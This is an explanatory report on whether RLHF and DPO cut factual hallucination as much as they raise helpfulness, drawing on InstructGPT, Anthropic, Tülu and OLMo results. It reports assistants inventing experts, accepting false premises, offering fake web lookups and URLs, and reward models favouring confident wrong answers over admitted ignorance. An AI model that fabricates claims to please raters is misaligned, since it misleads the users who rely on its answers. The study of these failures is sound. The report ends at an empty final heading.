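# Does preference tuning reduce factual hallucination as much as it improves helpfulness?

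## How preference tuning works, and how helpfulness and hallucination are measured

Preference tuning is a stage in training AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A developer collects judgements from people, or from a model used in their place, about which of two or more answers to the same request is better, then trains the assistant to give more answers like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Almost every widely used chat and coding assistant has gone through some version of this stage, which is much of the reason they follow instructions readily and sound agreeable.

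Assistants also hallucinate, meaning that they present false or unsupported statements as fact. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, reported that raters preferred the tuned models' answers and that these models made fewer things up than the model they started from. It is harder to settle whether the two gains are similar in size and whether the preference judgements produced both. The answers depend on what the training rewards and what the usual measures count.

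### From base model to tuned assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Most of the assistant's factual knowledge comes from this stage. The resulting model, called the base model, is trained to continue text, so it may not answer a question it is given. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of Peru?" with another quiz question.

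In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this step.

Writing good example answers takes a long time, and ranking answers is easier. So the SFT model next produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater ranks them. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

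The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual statistical assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices: the wider the gap between two answers' scores, the likelier a rater is to pick the higher one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

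$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. The reward model's score is $r_\phi$, with $\phi$ its adjustable parameters. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If the winner scores one point above the loser, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the loser scores one point above the winner, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary.

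Now the assistant itself changes. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, answers prompts, receives a score from the reward model for each answer, and shifts towards whatever scores well. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the assistant's own answers. In the second, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, training could push the assistant toward strange answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake, since the reward model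 is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02 and, in their main models, added a term for next-word prediction on pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered scores on several standard language tests.

In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The optimal model's probability for each answer is the SFT model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model scores a confident wrong date 0.2 points above an honest "I am not sure". The optimal model's odds of giving the wrong date rather than "I am not sure" are then $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the SFT model's odds. If "I am not sure" scored 0.2 points higher instead, the odds would shift toward it by the same factor.

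Rafailov and colleagues used that solution to get rid of the separate reward model. Turn the formula round and the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the assistant directly. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

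$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h(y)$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for answer $y$, which measures how much more likely the assistant is than the SFT model to give that answer. The two models start out identical, so $h$ is zero for every answer. Training then raises $h$ for the winner relative to the loser, giving the most weight to pairs that the assistant still orders wrongly. As in RLHF, $\beta$ controls how strongly the assistant is kept close to the SFT model.

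### Where truth comes in

None of these formulas has a term for truth, so factual accuracy affects the assistant only through the label recording which answer the rater preferred. Training penalizes an error if the rater catches it and marks the answer down. If the rater misses the error, or forgives it because the answer is otherwise better, it goes unpenalized, and an invented detail that makes the answer look more thorough will be rewarded.

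Ouyang and colleagues instructed the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when labelling the training data. The prompts did not often require factual answers. In the reward model's data, 45.6% were requests for open-ended generation and 12.4% were open questions. The raters were also generally told to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which presumably left fewer labels where errors are hardest to spot.

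Preference labels can teach accuracy. The same raters had instructions to reward epistemic humility, and InstructGPT came out hedging too much, sometimes refusing to commit on questions with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the raters preferred hedged answers. The labels evidently taught the model caution, but how much factual accuracy labels teach depends on who is judging, how long they have and whether they look things up.

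Verifiable-reward training may use much the same learning algorithm as preference tuning, but its reward comes from checking the answer rather than from people's preferences. For example, a program might run tests on a piece of code or compare a final answer with a known one. KnowRL, one such scheme described in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), includes a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for openly declining to answer. Developers now commonly apply both kinds of training to the same assistant, so a fall in its error rate may not be due to preference tuning.

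### Two kinds of hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) distinguishes closed-domain from open-domain hallucination. In closed-domain hallucination, the model is told to use only a supplied text but adds something the text does not contain. A summary that mentions a resignation absent from the article is a closed-domain hallucination even if the resignation happened. Open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world when there is no particular text to check it against.

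Closed-domain errors are easier to catch than open-domain errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that a checker can compare a closed-domain answer with its source and reject it if it is wrong, so there is no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur. The paper argues that there is such a reason for open-domain errors. A training method may therefore reduce errors in summaries but barely improve the accuracy of the model's claims about history or medicine.

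The literature also uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, whose meanings depend on the date of the paper. In the older usage, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither confirms nor refutes. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) changed the meanings, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Intrinsic now means unsupported by the information supplied with the request, and extrinsic means unsupported by what should have been in the model's pretraining data. The made-up resignation is extrinsic in the old sense and intrinsic in the new. The newer terms are close to closed-domain and open-domain, except that extrinsic hallucinations are judged against training data and open-domain ones against the world.

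Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition of hallucination involves an implicit choice of which reference to count as true. In their example, a model is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering might not. A claim that some method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is hard to interpret without knowing which reference the testers used.

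### Measuring helpfulness

The standard measure of helpfulness is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. In each comparison, a human or model judge sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. Two equally good models score 50%. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the chosen answers are.

A win rate also depends on the criteria the judges had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritize helpfulness when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so "preferred" meant something different in each. Any win rate reflects truthfulness to some unknown degree, so it isn't a measure of helpfulness alone.

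Instruction-following checks are narrower. A rater or program checks whether the answer obeyed an explicit constraint, such as a two-paragraph limit, or attempted the right task. These checks depend less on taste, but an answer can pass all of them and still be entirely false.

### Measuring false statements

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the reference point for short questions. It contains 4,326 questions, each with a single undisputed answer. A grader marks every reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy, error rate and abstention rate are the respective shares of all questions, so they sum to 100%.

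Old scores from that paper show why accuracy alone is not enough. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o was more accurate but also gave far more wrong answers. Wei and colleagues describe a score that subtracts a penalty $p$ for each wrong answer. With $p$ at 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude −7.2, so Claude ranks higher. Choosing $p$ requires a judgement about how bad a false answer is, which experiments cannot determine.

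SimpleQA's error rates are also weak evidence of how often models make factual errors in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong.

A related measure is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage along with its answer, or by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer recurs. When a well-calibrated model states 75% confidence, it is right three quarters of the time. Calibration can worsen even as the error rate falls. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, and interprets them as a trade-off in which hallucinations decreased but calibration got worse.

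Long answers need to be scored claim by claim, because one paragraph may hold thirty claims, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits an answer into short statements that each carry one piece of information, then computes claim precision, the share of those statements that a chosen source supports (Wikipedia, in their tests on biographies). This measure leaves out prompts the model declined to answer and gives no credit for saying more, so a model can score well by answering rarely or briefly, as Min and colleagues acknowledge.

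Length itself affects accuracy. Min and colleagues found that claims late in an answer were wrong more often than early ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, varied only the requested length. GPT-4o's biographies were 94.5% precise at 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. To test whether early mistakes cause later ones, they planted a false date in the opening sentence, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. Precision fell because the model stayed on one topic, used up its reliable facts and went on to less reliable ones. So training that lengthens answers will tend to lower precision even if the model's knowledge has not changed.

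Later measures try to credit coverage too. SAFE checks claims against Google Search instead of a single Wikipedia page. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, and adds a recall term. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, and $K$ the number of correct claims that a good answer should contain,

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

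*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses these formulas and labels $P$ "factuality" and $R$ "helpfulness", so under this definition a helpful answer is one with enough true claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the count with a list of facts the answer should cover, weighted by importance. All of these scores are sensitive to how they are measured. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source, judge or $K$ changed them more than any training method did.

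TruthfulQA, an older benchmark still in wide use, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Its current form has 790 questions, each paired with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that was not given the questions. It picked out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy using six surface features, such as the number of negations, so a better score may partly reflect style.

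### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers a question with 10 factual claims before tuning, 8 of them true. After tuning, it answers the same question with 25 claims, 18 of them true.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 8 | 18 |
| False claims | 2 | 7 |
| Claim precision | 80% | 72% |
| F1 with K = 20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| F1 with K = 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

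A judge may well prefer the longer answer, because it contains more than twice as many true facts and its seven false claims look no different from the true ones unless the judge checks them. The model's claim precision fell, and a reader who believes every claim now ends up with seven false beliefs instead of two. Its F1 score rose a lot if a full answer should contain 20 facts, but fell slightly if 8 would be enough. A test that only checks whether an answer contains any false claim would show no change, because both answers contain at least one.

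Only ten of the fifteen added claims (67%) are true. A reader who will check every claim gains ten facts, but someone about to act on the answer might have been better off with the shorter answer.

### What "as much as" can mean

Suppose tuning lifts a model's win rate from 50% to 70% and cuts its error rate from 40% to 30%. These changes of 20 and 10 points don't show that helpfulness improved twice as much as accuracy, because the win rate depends on the opponent. A weaker opponent would raise the win rate without changing the model or its error rate, which has a natural zero. A study can establish whether false statements fell at all, per question, per claim or per answer, and whether the training step that raised the win rate also caused that drop.

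That last point depends on which model researchers compare the tuned model with. Many use the base model, so their comparison shows the effect of everything after pretraining, including SFT. The base model is a weak baseline because it hasn't been trained to answer questions, and a few examples in its prompt can narrow the gap considerably.

Comparing the tuned model with its own SFT version isolates the effect of the preference judgements, so it is the relevant comparison for this report's question. Comparing the tuned model with the base model can give a different answer. In closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made up material about half as often as base GPT-3, but more often than the SFT model.

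Companies mostly publish a third kind of comparison, between a new release and an old one. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. These figures are useful to someone deciding whether to switch, but they can't be used to isolate the effect of preference judgements, because both models had been through RLHF and GPT-4 was also more capable and had training data aimed specifically at hallucination. For assistants released in 2026, verifiable-reward training and web search are two more possible causes of any improvement.

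## InstructGPT: the first large comparison

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tested the base model, the SFT model and the RLHF model on the same requests, which gives a rough idea of what each training step contributed. In their headline figures, the RLHF model was much more helpful and truthful than the base model. Raters also clearly preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model, even though the RLHF model made things up more often when working from a supplied text.

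### How the study worked

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, in versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts). At each size, they trained an SFT model and two RLHF models. One RLHF model learned only from the reward model's scores. The other, which they called InstructGPT, also kept training on next-word prediction.

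Most of the reward model prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts came from customers using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The test set contained 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed no training data.

The contractors who labelled the training data also judged the results. They ranked the answers, scored each one from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific faults, including hallucination. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, and usually only one judged each comparison, so individual judgments are noisy.

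To make the comparison fairer to GPT-3, the researchers also tested it with a few-shot prefix, a short text with worked examples. Two of them spent an hour each looking for a good prefix, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score.

### What raters preferred

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They preferred it to GPT-3 with the prefix in 71 ± 4%, so prompting closed a fair part of the gap without any training. Raters even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often and was less likely to attempt the wrong task. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

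The SFT model is the more relevant baseline for measuring the effect of the preference judgements. InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model.

These wins don't measure helpfulness alone, because raters in the final evaluation were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, whereas helpfulness came first in labeling the training data. They were still to prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. InstructGPT won anyway, which suggests that helpfulness and truthfulness rarely conflicted in the answers raters saw, or that raters rarely noticed when they did.

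### Truthfulness compared with GPT-3

On closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. The claim that InstructGPT hallucinates half as much as GPT-3 comes from these figures.

The study measured open-domain truthfulness with TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, which then had 817 questions. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. Ouyang and colleagues state in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, they describe the improvement in human ratings as small but significant.

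The choice of grader probably explains much of that difference. Evans, Lin and Hilton, who created the benchmark, wrote in a 2022 post that an earlier version of the InstructGPT paper had used an automatic grader, a copy of GPT-3 trained on human verdicts. This grader predicted human truthfulness ratings with about 90% accuracy for older models but overrated InstructGPT. In its training data, answers with caveats tended to be true, and InstructGPT produced a lot of caveats. InstructGPT also wrote long answers that mentioned concrete facts without necessarily asserting them, which the grader could wrongly rate as informative. When Evans and colleagues had people grade a random subset, InstructGPT's scores were lower.

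The gain on TruthfulQA also depended on model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, although raters greatly preferred its answers to customers' prompts.

### Did RLHF make hallucination worse?

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, gives figures for all three stages, pooled over the three model sizes:

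| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as the SFT model, and the gap is even wider if the paper's 21% is the better figure for InstructGPT. The evidence that RLHF makes hallucination worse is weaker than the table suggests, though some readers have drawn that conclusion.

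Only 11.8% of the test prompts, about 377, were closed-domain. If raters judged all of them for each model, the margin of error on the 9.4-point gap would be about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the comparison covers only closed-domain tasks, so it doesn't measure how often either model misstates a date when it has no text to consult.

Pooling results across model sizes is another problem, because the TruthfulQA results show that RLHF can help a large model without helping a small one. The gap for the 175-billion-parameter models, which most people would care about most, could be larger or smaller than the average.

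The biggest weakness is that RLHF did not start from the SFT model in the table. That model was trained for 16 passes over the example answers. Ouyang and colleagues started the RLHF models from a separate model, trained for only two passes with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Less training on the examples may have left that starting model closer to GPT-3, with a hallucination rate well above 7.8%. Without its rate, we can't tell whether the preference step raised or lowered hallucination.

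Length may also matter, because the hallucination label is a yes or no for the whole answer, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a hallucination. The contractors' example answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a model trained to imitate them over 16 passes will presumably be brief. On a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the SFT model gave very short or degenerate responses. Evans and colleagues, by contrast, found that InstructGPT almost always wrote long ones.

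Other closed-domain scores are mixed. In SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a supplied paragraph and should reply "Not in background" when the answer isn't there. At the largest size, the SFT model scored 57.7 and InstructGPT 59.9. On QuAC, a similar test in the form of a conversation, the SFT model led by 45.2 to 41.6. Neither test shows mistakes close to doubling, though both measure word overlap with a reference answer and so penalize wordiness as well as error.

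The paper also breaks down the automatic TruthfulQA scores by training stage. For the 175-billion-parameter models, with the second RLHF model included, they were:

| | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF without next-word prediction | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: false | 71.6% | 48.5% | 24.5% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary prompt: true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| Told to decline unless certain: false | 56.2% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 39.0% |
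| Told to decline unless certain: true and informative | 24.2% | 20.6% | 58.8% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, InstructGPT gave far fewer false answers than the SFT model. But when the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, InstructGPT was wrong more than twice as often as the SFT model. The SFT model achieved its low error rate mostly by declining to answer, since only a fifth of its answers were both true and informative.

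The RLHF model without next-word prediction did best on every row. The preference judgements therefore probably didn't cause InstructGPT to lose to the SFT model in one setting, and the extra training on internet text is a more likely cause. All of these scores come from the grader that overrates hedged answers, so the true advantage of both RLHF models is smaller than it looks. The grader is less likely to explain the 33-point difference between the two RLHF models, though it could have contributed if one of them hedged more.

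The study does establish that preference tuning can't be credited with halving closed-domain hallucination, because training on example answers cut it by four fifths without any preference judgements. The increase in hallucination from the SFT model to InstructGPT was also too small to affect the win rate much, even with raters who put truth first. An extra 9.4 points on 11.8% of prompts is about one more flawed answer in ninety.

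SFT may also look unusually good in this test. John Schulman, an InstructGPT co-author, later argued that imitation teaches a model to hallucinate when the example answers contain facts it doesn't know. Closed-domain tasks largely avoid that problem because the facts are in the prompt. Later findings are also mixed. *TruthRL* (2025) found that plain SFT raised hallucination, especially when the model had no retrieved documents, and that RLHF did better than plain SFT on truthfulness. But Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning often led to more false facts.

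The models OpenAI sold at the time provide little evidence on this question. OpenAI noted in the announcement that the deployed versions used a slightly different training method from the one in the paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's best-known models of 2022, was not an RLHF model, though it was widely believed to be one, so anecdotes about its truthfulness are not evidence about RLHF.

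### Hedging and false premises

Some of InstructGPT's errors are hard to count in a hallucination rate. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's density, and offered several possible outcomes, even though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. The researchers suspected that this over-hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility.

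Evans and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often answered that the truth depended on several factors, which it listed, instead of giving a definite answer. Such an answer sounds careful but misinforms the reader if the question isn't hard, or is hard for other reasons. A rater who rewards caution without checking whether it is warranted will reward such answers too.

InstructGPT also produced answers that treated false premises as true. Its answer to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating included a claim that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Further theories followed, and then a statement that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. GPT-3's reply, about tasting the essence of enlightenment, was no more accurate, but few people would have believed it. Invented experts like those in InstructGPT's answer are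 more likely to mislead someone when the topic is more plausible.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained few prompts with false premises, so the models didn't learn to handle them. Putting helpfulness first may also have contributed, because an answer that accepts a false premise can look more helpful than one that objects. Under their guidelines for the final evaluation, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading.

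The InstructGPT researchers thought that deliberately collecting prompts that make the model fail could greatly reduce both faults. They picked their examples to illustrate the problem and didn't measure how common either fault was.

### Anthropic's early assistant

In a second study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, another AI developer, applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They skipped SFT on human-written answers and started from models trained to behave as if a long prompt had asked them to be helpful, honest and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For a separate set of data on harmful requests, they picked the more harmful reply.

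RLHF improved the larger models' scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the effect grew with model size. This fits the InstructGPT result, where the smallest model was the exception. Bai and colleagues presume that telling crowdworkers "lying isn't helpful" contributed to the improvement.

The two largest RLHF models beat their base models on five of six standard tests, but not on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. Preference judgements can encourage a model to avoid popular myths, which it must do to score well on TruthfulQA, but they are a poor way to teach it thousands of facts it never learned.

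The crowdworkers were not expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though dead links are among the easiest falsehoods to catch. Models were already inventing sources before RLHF, so these preferences could reward the habit. Evans and colleagues had noticed that an earlier 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, tuned without RLHF, often offered to look something up, though it had no web access, and sometimes supplied a fake web address.

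Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on pairs of replies in which one was clearly more helpful, honest or harmless. It scored the better reply higher in 86% of pairs. In all three of the pairs it got wrong with high confidence, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The worst error involved a question about how US presidential elections work. One reply apologized for not knowing and suggested Google. The other fluently described an Electoral College with 270 electors, 250 of them needed to win (the real numbers are 538 and 270). The reward model scored the second reply much higher.

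Anthropic's researchers had written that reply by hand, and the reward model had trained only on replies from AI models, which may be why its score was so wrong. Still, reinforcement learning against such scores would push an assistant towards confident errors. Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty, and were more hopeful about methods that don't depend on human feedback, because much of what is true can be checked without asking anyone's opinion.

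## Open models tested after each training stage

The InstructGPT study couldn't isolate the effect of the preference judgements, because its RLHF models didn't start from the SFT model that served as their baseline. Open models allow a cleaner test, because some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every training stage, and each stage starts from the previous checkpoint. In the Tülu and OLMo models, the preference stage raised win rates a lot and TruthfulQA scores moderately, but did little to improve recall of obscure facts. In an academic experiment, TruthfulQA accuracy fell by a quarter, but most of that fall came from SFT.

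### A fall in truthfulness after RLHF

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tuned four small base models, Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 of the comparisons Anthropic had collected for its early assistant. In the SFT step, they trained each model to imitate the replies crowdworkers had preferred. Li and colleagues then tuned one copy of each SFT model with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The reward model for PPO correctly predicted the human choice on 69% of pairs it hadn't seen.

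In the truthfulness test, the models picked one of four or five answers to each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods, and SFT caused most of the drop.

The 25% drop in truthfulness is probably a relative change, because the study's 31% improvement in machine ethics is. The untuned models failed to recognise 56.8% of immoral acts, compared with 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, which is an average relative drop of about 31%. If the truthfulness figure was calculated the same way, a model that started at 40% accuracy would have ended at 30%. Random guessing scores 20 to 25% on the truthfulness test, so small models may have started too close to chance for their scores to drop much.

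The ethics gain may reflect a general drift towards saying yes rather than better moral judgement. Li and colleagues asked the models whether each of 983 acts was against human morality. All 983 were, so a model that always said yes would get a perfect score. The same drift would also explain the result of a separate bias test, where the share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%.

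The study also has no measure of helpfulness, so it can't show whether truthfulness kept pace with it.

Li and colleagues' explanation of their toxicity results suggests why SFT and preference tuning might have opposite effects. The preferred replies in Anthropic's data were less toxic than the rejected ones, but 5.7% of them were still highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT trains the model to copy the preferred replies, including their faults, whereas PPO and DPO train it on the difference between preferred and rejected replies. The same could be true of false statements, particularly as the crowdworkers did little fact-checking, but the study didn't measure how many false statements the replies contained.

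### Tracing the changes to training examples

Li and colleagues also tried to work out which training examples had caused the changes. The direct way is to retrain the model without an example and see what happens, which costs far too much for 100,000 examples. They used influence functions instead, which estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

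Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is a test example and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and the Hessian $H$ describes how the gradients change. A negative score means more weight on $z$ would lower the loss on $z'$. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is too large to compute, so Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf.

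They used a different loss for each training step: next-word prediction for SFT, the reward model's loss for PPO and the DPO loss for DPO. The test examples paired the model's answers from before and after the step. They flipped the sign of each score, divided by the largest and averaged the results to get a contribution score between −1 and 1. A high score means that many examples pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. A score near or below zero usually means that a few examples accounted for most of the change.

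This is a plausible way to find suspect data, but the evidence that it works is thin. Li and colleagues didn't remove the flagged examples and retrain. They had already picked the examples they print by hand as likely to do harm, and the scores of those examples then mostly matched their expectations. They also justify the method by calling the losses convex, but the original derivation requires losses that are convex in the network's parameters, and these aren't.

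### Scores for Tülu 3 and OLMo

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. It applies the recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in three stages: SFT on about 940,000 prompts, DPO, and training with verifiable rewards on mathematics and explicit instructions. Ai2 also trains its own OLMo models from scratch. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes four sizes tuned with much the same recipe, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later generation tuned with new preference data. Ai2 has since released Olmo Hybrid (2026), which mainly makes pretraining more efficient.

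The table gives scores in per cent after SFT, after DPO and for the final model. AlpacaEval 2 is a length-corrected win rate, as judged by a model, and IFEval is an automated check of instruction following. PopQA consists of short factual questions, many about obscure people and things.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | TruthfulQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 |
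| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 | – | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.4 → 9.5 → 9.1 | 50.5 → 67.1 → 70.1 | 42.1 → 46.4 → 48.7 | 12.7 → 12.3 → 12.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.2 → 27.9 → 29.1 | 66.9 → 73.0 → 72.3 | 48.6 → 56.0 → 56.5 | 23.6 → 23.5 → 23.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 11.5 → 38.3 → 39.5 | 68.6 → 80.2 → 82.6 | 57.1 → 63.9 → 64.3 | 29.4 → 29.0 → 28.8 |
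| OLMo 2 32B | 16.9 → 44.1 → 42.8 | 72.4 → 83.8 → 85.6 | 61.3 → 73.5 → 73.2 | 35.4 → 36.4 → 37.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | – | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | – | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate of every model, by 7 points for the smallest model and by 18 to 28 points for the others. IFEval gains ranged from 0 to 17 points and were smallest for models that already scored above 80% after SFT.

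DPO raised the scores of all six models tested on TruthfulQA by 4 to 12 points. The score, known as MC2, is the share of a model's probability that goes to the true answers in a list of true and false ones. DPO therefore cut the share going to false answers by between 7% (OLMo 2 1B) and 32% (OLMo 2 32B) in relative terms.

PopQA scores hardly changed at the DPO stage in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, with differences ranging from −2.3 to +1.0 points. The largest fall was in Tülu 3 70B, which also had one of the two largest TruthfulQA gains. Lambert and colleagues chose their training data while tracking all four tests, which may have inflated the scores. This makes the flat PopQA results more convincing, because the scores barely rose even though PopQA was one of the tests being tracked.

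In Olmo 3, DPO raised PopQA scores by 4 to 5 points, but the final stage reversed most or all of the gain, and the 7B model ended up below its SFT score. PopQA counts only correct answers, so the drop could mean more false answers or more refusals.

*Olmo 3* also reports SimpleQA results for its 7B model, which scored 74.2% after SFT, 79.8% after DPO and 79.3% at the end of training. The model could search the web, so these scores are weak evidence of what it knows. Without search, the final model scored 3.3%.

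### Why the results disagree

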